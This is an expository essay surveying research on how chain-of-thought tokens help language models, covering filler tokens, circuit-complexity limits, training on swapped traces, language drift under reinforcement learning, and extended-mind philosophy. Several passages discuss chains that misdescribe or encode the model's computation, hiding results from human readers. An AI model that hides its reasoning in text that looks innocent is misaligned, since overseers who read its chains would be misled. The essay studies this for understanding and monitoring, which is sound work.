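The main task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. The researchers trained a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million weights, on ten million lists. Half of the training examples contained a written chain with the sum of every pair, and the other half had dots instead. On lists of 12 three-digit items, the model was always right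 when it had dots before the answer. A model trained to answer immediately reached only 66%, close to chance, after five times as many passes through the data.

The dots give the network extra positions for computation. At one dot, a layer can add the first and second items, and at the next dot it can add the first and third. The following layer checks whether another item brings each sum to zero, so at the final token the network only has to check whether any dot had a match. The researchers confirmed that the dots held useful results by freezing all of the network except its last attention layer, which they retrained with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

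But the whole calculation still fits in four layers. The dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they carry no result back to the first layer, and a thousand dots allow no longer a chain of dependent operations than ten do. As long as the number of dots grows at most polynomially with input length, the transformer remains inside TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, dots cannot replace the written orders in the five-object problem for shuffles of every length.

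The model had difficulty learning to use the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than without them. In eight of nine runs, it also gained nothing when the written chains in its training data were serial, with later steps depending on earlier ones. Most human reasoning in ordinary text is serial, which may explain why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had shown no benefit from filler in earlier tests.

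Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models, with only five examples containing filler in the prompt. On a two-step task about letter positions, DeepSeek V3 rose from 61% to 70%. On a task that required adding two facts, Kimi K2 rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens as filler, while DeepSeek V3 rose only from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots. Filler placed before the question did not help, which fits the explanation, because the computation at those positions has no access to the question.

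These gains are much smaller than those from written chains in the best-known cases. Vennam, Valente and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, compared the two directly in a small model trained to multiply two-digit numbers. The model was never right when it answered immediately, but it was right 7% of the time with a special "thinking token" and 92% of the time with written calculations. Vennam and colleagues attribute the gap to the training, in which a single token had to serve for every kind of step and so received confused signals. The gap therefore isn't a clean measure of what depth contributes.

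Filler tokens also make the benefit of ordinary chains harder to interpret. If a model does better with a chain than without one, some of the improvement may come from the extra computation at the added token positions, whatever the tokens are.

### Splitting a hard choice into easier ones

Extra computational depth cannot explain all the benefits of chain-of-thought. Wei and colleagues' model solved the cafeteria problem only when it wrote out the steps, but the problem takes one subtraction and one addition, and large models have far more than two layers.

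Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer an explanation that would apply even to a network with unlimited depth. They treat answering a question as choosing one of N possible answers. For a network trained on D examples, they derive an error that grows like

N^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

where d is the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary. More possible answers make the task harder in two ways. There are fewer training examples for each answer, and the inputs that call for different answers lie closer together, so the network has to draw finer distinctions.

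A chain replaces the one large choice with several small ones. Three choices among 10 options distinguish 1,000 answers, just as one choice among 1,000 does. The options multiply while the errors, at worst, add up. With d = 4 and N = 1,000, the formulas give these values, leaving out the factor that depends on the training data:

| Steps | Options at each step | Error at each step | Total error, at most |
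|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 14.1 |
| 30 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 33.7 |

(The number of options can be a fraction because it is an effective number. When several routes lead to the same answer, a wrong turn doesn't always matter.)

Three steps cut the error to less than a third, but thirty steps produce more error than none. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), or about 7 in this example. If a question has very few possible answers, splitting it into steps only increases the error. That might be why "Let's think step by step" lowered GPT-3's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, though the theory wasn't designed to explain that result.

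Nadgir and colleagues found some support for this in real models. Qwen3-32B predicted each next token in a worked solution to a GSM8K problem with much more certainty than it predicted the final answer when it had to answer immediately. They also varied the instructions to make models write shorter or longer chains. Intermediate lengths produced the fewest errors for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and a harder set of mathematics problems, and for DeepSeek-V3 on most of the AIME problems. The hardest AIME problems showed no clear optimum, and the researchers don't regard the tests as conclusive.

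The theory also assumes that the model can already tell which next steps are plausible and only has to choose among them. This assumption suits arithmetic better than creative writing. In a hard proof, most of the difficulty may be in finding a plausible step.

### Errors that accumulate

Every written step is another opportunity for a mistake. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects an error, then a chain of k steps is entirely correct with probability pᵏ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step chain is entirely correct about 37% of the time, and a 500-step chain less than 1% of the time. For a 1,000-step chain to be entirely correct 90% of the time, the model would have to average only about one mistake in 9,500 steps.

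A mistake does more damage in some tasks than in others. In the five-object problem, applying the same swap to two different orders leaves them different, so a wrong row makes every later row wrong unless another mistake cancels it. In a proof, a false step may be harmless if nothing later relies on it.

Correction changes these figures considerably. The earlier steps are still in the input, so later passes can check them, and a model can write that a step was wrong and redo it. If it catches nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm, 99% accuracy per step becomes 99.9%, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. Current models must be either very accurate or good at correcting themselves, because GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the planning tests described earlier. At 99% accuracy per step without correction, the chance of that would have been about 3 in 100 million.

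### What the theorems leave open

The theorems are stronger evidence of what models cannot do than of what they do. A limit such as TC⁰ applies to every possible setting of the weights, so training cannot overcome it in any model that fits the assumptions. The results showing that chains of thought add computational power prove only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed such weights by hand, as did Li and colleagues, and neither proof shows that training would find them.

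Training sometimes teaches a model to use intermediate tokens. Li and colleagues' small transformers learned to track the order of five objects from examples that included every correct intermediate order. Pfau and colleagues' model learned to use dots with one kind of training, but not when it was trained on dots alone.

A 500-token chain therefore gives a 60-layer model room for 30,000 layers of dependent work, but the model may use hardly any of it.

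## Tokens as stored state, and what they mean to the model

A chain of thought adds computational power if it makes results from one pass available to later ones, even if its words don't describe those results in a way a person would understand. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) build a general account of chains on this point in *State over Tokens*, treating the tokens as state, the information that one step of a process leaves for the next. A chess position is state in this sense because a player can continue from it without knowing the earlier moves. Many different games can lead to the same position.

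### The whiteboard and the Catalan numbers

Levy and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered. Between resets, the person can read the board, think, and add one word, and this repeats until the solution is on the board. The person represents the model, the ten seconds represent the limited computation in one forward pass, and the words represent tokens.

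In symbols, if S(k) is the text after k new tokens and M is the model, then

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. S(0) is the user's question. (To allow for the random choice of tokens, Levy and colleagues treat the random numbers as part of M's input.)

To show what a reader can and can't learn from the board, they replace the language model with a simple function that computes Catalan numbers, which count, among other things, the ways to put brackets into a product. There are 5 ways for a product of four factors and 42 for a product of six. Each new number is the sum of the products of the earlier numbers, paired from opposite ends. The last column shows a variant that adds 10 to everything it writes.

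| Call | Calculation | Function writes | Variant writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 1×1 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 1×1 + 1×1 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 1×2 + 1×1 + 2×1 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 1×5 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 5×1 | 14 | 24 |
| 6 | 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 | 42 | 52 |

The sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 omits the multiplications and additions, though a reader might take it for a complete record of the work. It also doesn't show which method was used, since another rule gets 42 from the 14 alone, as 14 × 18 ÷ 6. Both methods leave the same text but use it differently. If someone changed the 2 on the board to a 3 just before the last call, the method in the table would give 47 and the other would still give 42. Levy and colleagues also imagine a function that computes two numbers at each call and writes only the second, which would leave just 1, 5, 42.

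The variant illustrates a different error, that of assuming the model uses symbols as we do. Before each calculation, the variant subtracts 10 from every number on the board, and afterwards it adds 10 to the result. At the end, it subtracts 10 from the last number to report 42. It works as well as the original, but anyone who reads 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 as ordinary numbers will be misled. Levy and colleagues suggest that a model could likewise use a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something other than reconsidering.

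In this sense, a token's meaning to a model depends on what leads the model to write it and how later passes use it. The variant writes 15 when the number is 5 and later treats 15 as 5, which is enough for 15 to mean 5 in that process. A token means the same thing to the model and the reader when the model both writes it and later uses it in the ordinary way.

### Whether tokens are the only carrier

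Levy and colleagues call the tokens the "sole" carrier of information between passes. They point out that people use a scratchpad to supplement their memory, whereas a model has no other memory. They don't count the KV cache as an exception, because the tokens determine its contents.

The tokens do determine everything a later pass can use, but they may not express it. The question and the random numbers used in sampling together determine the whole chain and the answer, just as "6th?" determines 42, yet a reader can't find 42 in the question. Similarly, the tokens determine the activations at every earlier position, but a reader may find nothing in the words that corresponds to those activations.

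Unlike the person in the whiteboard story, who has only the words after a wipe, a transformer can also use attention to retrieve the results of the computation at every earlier position. Suppose the network computes that 6 + 7 is 13 at the word "so", but the next word it writes is "the". Ten tokens later, attention can retrieve the 13 from the position of "so", even though 13 doesn't appear in the text.

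In a note added to a shorter web version of the paper, Levy and colleagues write that, to match a real transformer, the person should reread the board from the beginning in every cycle, trying to predict each word and so reconstructing the mental work that led to it. Only the board then has to survive the wipe, but the person can also use the reconstructed work. The rows of dots in Pfau and colleagues' experiment are an extreme case, since all the useful partial results were in the activations.

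Two kinds of information reach later passes only through the tokens. One is the outcome of the random choice. If "so" and "but" are about equally probable, only the chosen token determines how the text continues. The other is any result that the lower layers need, since the depth limit prevents them from getting it another way. But the model can do a lot of computation between one such result and the next without it appearing in the text.

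### Training on another maze's steps

The shifted Catalan numbers are a thought experiment. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained real models on written steps unrelated to the problem.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, using a standard search algorithm called A* to generate the steps. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of the steps taken from the start and the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It adds that cell's free neighbours to the list and repeats until it reaches the goal. The researchers had A* print a log as it ran. For instance, "create 5 7 c3 c6" records a new cell at column 5, row 7, three steps from the start and at least six from the goal. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every line a model wrote.

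The models had about 380 million weights and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started from random weights, with no earlier training on human language. Each trained on 500,000 mazes. For each maze, some models got only the correct path, some got the search log followed by the path, and some got the log of a different maze followed by the correct path. The table shows how often they found a valid path in new mazes of the same kind.

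| Training examples contained | Mazes without loops | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Only the path | 10.0% | (not reported) |
| The maze's own log, then the path | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Another maze's log, then the path | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log, but they still outperformed the models trained on correct logs, slightly on mazes without loops and by a wide margin on mazes with random walls. A second run of the random-wall models from different starting weights gave a similar gap, 86.8% for swapped logs against 64.9% for correct ones. Even the models trained on correct logs sometimes reached a valid path after an invalid log, in about 2% of their successes on mazes without loops and 19% on those with random walls.

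Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace's meaning to a reader is not why it helps, and suggest that consistency matters more. In a smaller experiment, accuracy dropped when they swapped only some of the logs and recovered when they swapped all of them.

Levy and colleagues cite this study among others, and suggest in their web version that text which looks like nonsense to us may have been encoded state for the model. That explanation doesn't fit the swapped logs, because the researchers paired logs and mazes at random, so nothing in a training log depended on its maze. A model that learned these examples well would write logs equally unrelated to the maze, and such logs can't store results about the maze in any code. If the log helps the model, the more likely reason is that thousands of extra tokens give the network more positions at which to compute, as dots do. The path is also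 a long series of tokens, so the model can still use the generation loop to keep track of where it is.

### A task that needs the right steps

Later work from the same research group had different results. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others. One asks for the number of organs in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees in the marsh and the organs in each manatee. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16. The models, which had 124 million weights, were again trained from scratch, this time on problems of up to 15 operations, and then tested on longer ones.

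| Training examples contained | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Correct steps, first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Steps from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| Only the answer | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

(A program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time.)

Here the swapped steps didn't help. Models trained on them solved most of the short problems, but so did models that answered immediately, and both were close to guessing on long problems. Only steps from the problem itself helped. The quantities in these problems have to be worked out in order, so it makes sense that unrelated text couldn't replace the real steps.

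The scrambled steps are more interesting for the question of meaning. The researchers randomly reordered the tokens in the first sentences of each solution and left the later sentences intact. The scrambled part was unreadable but still contained the names and numbers. None of these models' solutions passed the checking program, yet the models did much better than those without steps. When the researchers scrambled only the first 10% of sentences, accuracy was as good as with correct steps, even on long problems. The scrambled text is closer to the shifted Catalan numbers than the maze logs are, because it contained usable results in a form that a reader would reject.

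Puduppully and colleagues also checked the model trained only on correct steps. Invalid steps preceded 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23 operations. In about half of the cases at 23 operations, the arithmetic and the form of the steps were fine, and the error could be found only by comparing the steps with the problem. Usually a step had used the wrong quantity.

However, an invalid step can still be an accurate report of what the model computed. In the salt-marsh problem, two different quantities both equal 21. A model that adds the wrong one still gets the right total, and if it writes down what it added, its text is a poor derivation but an accurate record. A model can also write a perfect derivation and get its answer some other way. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that their checks establish whether the text is a correct solution, not whether it is a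 faithful account of the computation. The same is true of the maze experiments. They are evidence against inferring one from the other, but they don't test the descriptive claim directly.

### Kambhampati's position and Bubeck's

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of both studies, thinks they reveal something about reasoning models in general. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop calling intermediate tokens "reasoning traces" or "thinking". They accept that the tokens improve performance, and they don't rule out that some passages have a meaning people can understand. But they argue that nothing requires the tokens to have such a meaning, and that when they do, it may be a "fortuitous coincidence" that reflects the steps people wrote out in the training data. They make an exception for tool calls, such as a command to run a program, because software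 outside the model must be able to interpret them.

They also offer a tentative account of what the tokens do. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that makes the model more likely to succeed:

P(model solves T, given T + A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

On this account, training teaches a model to produce an A that is useful to it, and A doesn't have to be readable. Kambhampati and colleagues compare A to the strings of gibberish that an attacker can add to a prompt to make a model break its rules. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares the chain to mumbling words to jog one's memory. This fits his hypothesis of approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching.

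The formula is hard to dispute, but it also fits rival views. The numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 are also extra text that makes 42 more likely, and they help because they are intermediate results. If chains of thought helped mostly by prompting recall, text on a related theme should often do nearly as well as the correct steps. In the word problems, such text did far worse once the problems were long enough.

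Kambhampati gives another reason to doubt that models describe their steps before solving a problem. He told Quanta that, given how models are trained, describing the steps is much harder than guessing the solution. The opposite seems true for long calculations. For example, writing the order of five objects after one more swap is far easier than guessing their order after five hundred swaps.

The position paper's argument about the word "aha" is also too hasty. DeepSeek had pointed to a passage in which its model seemed to have a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a model has no internal state that could suddenly change, because each pass differs from the previous one only by one extra token. The input does differ only by that token, but the network may compute something new at the position of "aha" that every later pass can use. The lack of a separate memory doesn't settle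 whether this happens, so it has to be tested by experiment.

Their evidence about readers is stronger. In one of their studies, models learned more from DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering chains than from tidier ones, but people rated those chains the least interpretable. In another, people who saw a chain or a summary of it were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer.

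Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view of the chains. When Quanta asked whether OpenAI's solution to the geometry problem had relied on anything outside the chain, such as a proof-checking program, he answered that the model was "reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could look at the chain and see. He also thinks it is more productive to study what the models can do than to argue about how they do it.

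Bubeck's answer is that the model found the solution through its chain, without outside help, and that the chain's words can be read as a human's could. The first claim makes simple forms of retrieval implausible, because there was no existing solution to retrieve. Even if the model combined familiar pieces, as Kambhampati can reply, reliably picking the pieces that fit a problem nobody has solved is much of what people usually mean by reasoning. Outsiders can't check the second claim, because OpenAI published a rewritten summary instead of the chain itself. The experts who prepared the summary presumably understood a good deal of the original, but the summary doesn't show how much they had to leave out or reinterpret.

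### From small models to pretrained ones

A model trained from random weights can learn what tokens such as "create" or "21" mean only from its training examples. In the swapped logs, the researchers made sure that these tokens had no meaning for the maze in question. A large model starts reasoning training with patterns already learned from an enormous amount of human text, where what follows "so there are 21 manatees" usually depends on there being 21 manatees.

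Levy and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They suggest that pretraining on human language may lead models to store their results in ways that match the words' ordinary meaning, and that an elaborate code might take extra computation that the training does not favour. They leave the question open.

In one relevant test, Valmeekam and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with about 8 billion weights, and trained it further on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the search logs written in English sentences. Random walks through solid wall produced the "caves" in the table, and a different algorithm produced the mazes with long corridors.

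| Further training | Mazes like those in training | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the path | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct logs | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped logs | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

They see these results as preliminary support for their earlier findings, since the model trained on swapped logs did much better than the one with no further training. The fairer comparison is with the model trained only on paths, which also did much better. Swapped logs added almost nothing to that model's score, and lowered it on the caves. Correct logs raised the score a lot on the long corridors and a little on random walls, but also lowered it on the caves. These results don't show the large advantage that swapped logs had over no logs in the small models, 83% against 10%.

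Pretraining on human language doesn't guarantee, however, that a model will rely on the ordinary meaning of its steps. Kambhampati and colleagues report that when their group fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions by breaking them into sub-problems, the models trained on wrong intermediate steps outperformed those trained on correct ones. They also cite another group's experiment in which a model improved at mathematics and coding after training on solutions full of incorrect operations.

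In all of these experiments, though, researchers deliberately trained a model on wrong or irrelevant steps. The results show that a transformer can learn to write text before its answer that doesn't support the answer, but not how often this happens in a model trained on human-written working and then rewarded for correct answers. Puduppully and colleagues themselves warn against drawing direct conclusions about the leading models. For those models, it is more useful to ask whether reinforcement learning moves the chains away from the ordinary language they start with.

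### Whether training makes chains less readable

Sullivan and Koller (2026) study this question with proofs and experiments in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They define language drift as the distance between a model's text and human text, measured by how much worse the model predicts human text than an ideal predictor would. They prove that an outcome reward does not limit this distance, because a chain that leads to the right answer earns the same reward whether it is written in plain English or gibberish. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit it, because the model has to stay close to the examples.

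Sullivan and Koller also prove a theorem that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. But they measure drift in answers as well as chains. Because people sometimes give wrong answers, a model that wrote impeccable English and always answered correctly would count as infinitely far from human language. They recognise that the drift could lie entirely in the answers, but reply that if a chain people would follow to a wrong answer now leads to the right one, its meaning has changed. That is reasonable for problems people can't solve. For other problems, the theorem doesn't show that a model has to give up readable chains to improve.

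Sullivan and Koller trained versions of three small pretrained models on GSM8K, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating worked solutions. Other small models then read part of each chain, without the question, and tried to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the chains from reinforcement learning were harder to follow, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was practically no difference. Before training, 41% of Qwen's first answers were already correct, compared with 6% for Llama and 2% for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller infer that the language drifts when a model has to learn something new, but not when training only brings out an existing skill.

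In one example, a Llama model wrote about the cost of a dog when the relevant figure was the cost of grooming it. Llama and Gemma models from separate training runs also had more trouble reading each other's chains after reinforcement learning than after imitation, so they hadn't converged on a common new language. The link to new skills is plausible, but the evidence covers only three models and one set of problems. The comparison also favours imitation, because it trains directly on solutions that people wrote to be read.

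Larger models can drift much further. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words, nonsense and foreign characters into their chains, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' chains were more readable. According to Sullivan and Koller, removing the illegible parts made the models considerably less accurate, which suggests that the strange text helped them.

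Strange text in a chain of thought need not be useful to the model, and a private language can look the same as a useless habit. In the LessWrong discussion *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, one participant quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The participant doubts that this is an efficient code, since such a code would be unlikely to repeat a word, and thinks o3's style drifted because nothing in training kept it close to human usage.

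Training doesn't always make the steps worse. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models using reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the effect depended on the type of maze. In mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of successes with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%. In mazes without loops, accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, and nearly all successes still had a valid log. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the quality of written moves improved during reinforcement learning in two even smaller puzzle-solving models.

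Readability is also hard to measure. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define it inconsistently and often use a strong AI model as the judge. A chain can be coherent from sentence to sentence and still skip steps that only a strong reader can fill in. The 2026 evidence suggests that outcome rewards leave models free to drift away from ordinary language, and some have done so, but how far they drift varies with the model, the task and the rest of the training.

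### If the words misdescribe the process

If further research showed that chains of thought often misdescribe how models reach their answers, the implications for the causal and constitutive claims would depend on why the descriptions are wrong.

| Why the words mislead | Example | Causal claim | Constitutive claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stand for something else | Catalan numbers shifted by 10 | Holds | Can hold |
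| They leave out some of the work | Writing only every second Catalan number | Holds for what is written | Can hold, but for only part of the process |
| They have nothing to do with the problem | Logs from another maze | Fails for the content, though the extra tokens may help | Fails for the content |

The shifted numbers do everything that the ordinary ones do. Each depends on the ones before it, and the answer depends on them all. If the ordinary numbers are part of the calculation, the shifted ones seem to be too, just as a mathematician's working is still part of the mathematics when it is written in a private shorthand. The shift makes the numbers harder for a reader to understand but doesn't change their meaning to the function.

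Omissions affect the constitutive claim differently, by limiting how much of the reasoning can be in the text. A model may do most of the computation in its activations and write down a result only when the lower layers need it. The written results could still be part of the reasoning, but researchers would also have to study the forward passes to judge whether the whole process counts as reasoning.

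The swapped logs undermine both claims for the models that write them because they contain no information about the maze, so nothing the model works out about the maze can depend on their content. Their falseness as descriptions isn't the reason, since an equally false log could still store the right results in encoded form.

However, if the descriptive claim is false, a common argument for the causal claim fails too. People who read a sensible step followed by a correct answer tend to infer that the step led to the answer. That inference is unsafe if the words are an unreliable guide to the process, so the causal claim would need support from experiments that alter the chain.

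## Whether the extended-mind argument covers a model's own text

Even if experiments show that the content of a chain affects the answer, the chain may only be an aid to reasoning that takes place inside the network. The constitutive claim therefore also needs an argument for counting written symbols as part of the thinking. Philosophers have debated such an argument since 1998, mostly about people using pens and notebooks.

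### Pens, notebooks and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, start with the computer game Tetris, where players have to judge quickly whether a falling shape fits a gap. Players can imagine the shape turned by 90 degrees, which takes about a second, or press a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds in all. They often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the button does. They consider the implant's work as much a part of the player's thinking as ordinary imagination, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently, since it does the same job from outside the head.

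Philosophers now call the general rule the parity principle. If something in the world does a job we would readily count as part of someone's thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of their thinking. Clark, in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), adds the words "for that time", so the button is part of the player's thinking only while the player is using it. The principle only rules out excluding outside things because of where they are, and doesn't require them to work the way the brain does.

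Clark and Chalmers apply the extended-mind argument to long multiplication with pen and paper, where a person does some of the operations in their head and others by writing on the page. They also hold that a Scrabble player who rearranges the tiles to find a word is thinking and not just acting. They call the person and the tool a coupled system, in which each affects the other and both together control behaviour. The person does worse without the tool, as they would without part of their brain.

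Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, like Inga, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he checked. The objection that Otto only believed that the address was in the notebook applies equally to Inga, since one could say that she only believed that the address was in her memory. That would make the explanation longer and no better.

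Not every notebook would qualify. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when the information would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically trusts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, because people may acquire ordinary beliefs without being aware of it.

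Otto's notebook and a multiplication worked out on paper support different conclusions. The notebook example concerns standing beliefs, which Otto has to be able to use for months or years. The paper only has to last until the answer is ready, and nobody needs to have accepted its contents beforehand. A chain that a model writes to solve one problem is much more like the paper.

### A reconstruction for chains of thought

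Nobody seems to have published the full argument for text that a model writes for itself. There are near cases. *The Library Theorem* (2026) applies the parity principle to a transformer that looks things up in indexed files, and *Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies the same idea to a memory store for AI agents. From Clark and Chalmers' premises, the argument for a chain can be reconstructed as follows:

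1. If something outside a system does a job that would count as part of its reasoning if it happened inside, then it is part of the reasoning for that time.
2. While a model works on a problem, its chain holds intermediate results, and later passes use them to produce further results and the answer.
3. If the network held the same results in its activations and used them in the same way, they would count as part of its reasoning.
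4. So the chain is part of the model's reasoning while it works on the problem.

The inner counterpart in the third premise exists in at least one case. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step to get from Dallas to Austin within a single forward pass. A model could also write "Dallas is in Texas" and then answer Austin. If the activation for Texas was a step of reasoning, and the written word does the same job, then the written word seems to be a step too.

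Someone who thinks that nothing inside a language model counts as reasoning will reject the third premise, so the argument can't show that models reason. It shows only that a process that runs partly through text should have the same status as it would if it ran entirely inside the network.

The second premise is a specific form of the causal claim. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, concludes that models use their own written tokens as external memory. It also reports that models often follow several paths to an answer in parallel while writing a chain, so the written path may not be the one that produces the answer.

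A chain also meets most of the conditions on Otto's notebook, at least within one problem:

| Condition | How a chain compares |
|---|---|
| Constant use | Every pass receives the whole chain, but may give parts of it almost no weight |
| Easy access | Attention reaches any earlier token directly |
| Automatic trust | Models usually build on earlier steps, but sometimes check and redo them |
| Past endorsement | The model wrote every token, but the random choice may have picked an unlikely one |

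Occasional checking is not a serious failure, since people also check their sums and doubt their memories. *Memory in the Loop* makes speed the deciding factor for access. A store that answers in about 100 microseconds can serve as an agent's own working memory, while one that takes about 100 milliseconds is an outside service that interrupts the agent's reasoning. A chain does well by this standard because it is already in the input at every pass. Clark and Chalmers gave speed less importance. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and hold that she still believes what is in it, provided she can get at it without a struggle.

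### Influence without membership

The most familiar objection is that the argument confuses influencing a process with being part of it. A nerve, for example, makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical, but the release is not part of the contraction. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), Adams and Aizawa joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil can think that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy.

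In *The Extended Mind*, a collection of papers on the debate, Menary (2010) replies that the critics are thinking of one-way influence, as when a diary merely reminds someone of an appointment. The extended-mind argument instead concerns cases where inner and outer processes keep affecting each other and together determine what the person does.

This distinction is useful for chains because much of the text that influences a model isn't part of its reasoning. If the first number in the user's question, 4,786 + 2,957, were one larger, the answer should be one larger too, but nobody would call the question part of the model's reasoning. The model's passes don't affect the question. They do produce the carried 1, which results from the passes for the ones column and contributes to those for the tens column. The model can't rearrange its tokens as a Scrabble player rearranges tiles, but it can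 write a correction that changes what later passes do with an earlier mistake.

Two-way influence isn't enough to make a system cognitive. A thermostat and a heater affect each other without thinking, and Menary accepts that some coupled systems are not cognitive. The parity principle is supposed to identify which ones are, by having us consider what we would say if the whole process took place in the head. Adams and Aizawa want a firmer test, which they call a mark of the cognitive. They propose that thinking consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve underived content, meaning that does not come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook have their meaning only by convention.

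Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* and at greater length in *Supersizing the Mind*. No single neuron in a monkey's visual system thinks that it sees a spiral, but a neuron can still be part of the process by which the monkey sees one. The pencil joke is therefore no objection, because the question is whether a pencil or a notebook can be part of a thinking process, not whether it thinks by itself. To answer the objection about convention, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of pages they have seen, which they can read later. We would surely count these images as part of their memory, although the words in them are as conventional as those in Otto's notebook.

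Adams and Aizawa's test does not separate a chain of thought from the network that writes it. The test requires a cognitive process to involve some underived content, but the rest can be derived. If a network's activations have underived content, then so does the longer process that includes both activations and text. If they don't, perhaps because everything in a language model gets its meaning from the people whose writing it learned from, then a single pass through the network isn't cognitive either, and the text has no cognition to extend.

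The tokens of a chain may also have meanings that aren't conventional. In Levy and colleagues' shifted Catalan numbers, 52 stands for 42 rather than its usual value.

### Rupert's alternative

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts that people depend heavily on things outside their heads, but denies that this makes those things part of their thinking. On this view, which Rupert calls embedded cognition, thinking happens inside the person, who uses the environment to do it. Similarly, one can't understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

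For a language model, this would mean that the network does the reasoning and uses the chain as a tool. This view and the constitutive claim predict the same results for every experiment on chains. For example, both can explain why the final answer changes when someone changes a carried 1 to a 0. Rupert proposes to decide such cases by asking which view gives science better explanations, and to prefer the more conservative one if their explanations are equally good.

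Rupert's evidence comes from research on human memory. People who have learned that John is married to Sally take longer to learn that he is now married to Mary, because the old pair interferes with the new one. Someone who writes both pairs in a notebook has no such difficulty. People also remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they made up a sentence to connect them than if they read someone else's. There is no reason to expect this "generation effect" in a notebook, where an entry is equally easy to find whoever composed it. Rupert concludes that memories and written records are different kinds of thing and need different explanations.

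A transformer computes the same activations from the same tokens whoever wrote them, so it makes no difference whether the model wrote a sentence itself. In this respect, a chain of thought is like a notebook. But Clark never claimed that outside records work like human memory, and he points out that the parts of the brain also work very differently from one another.

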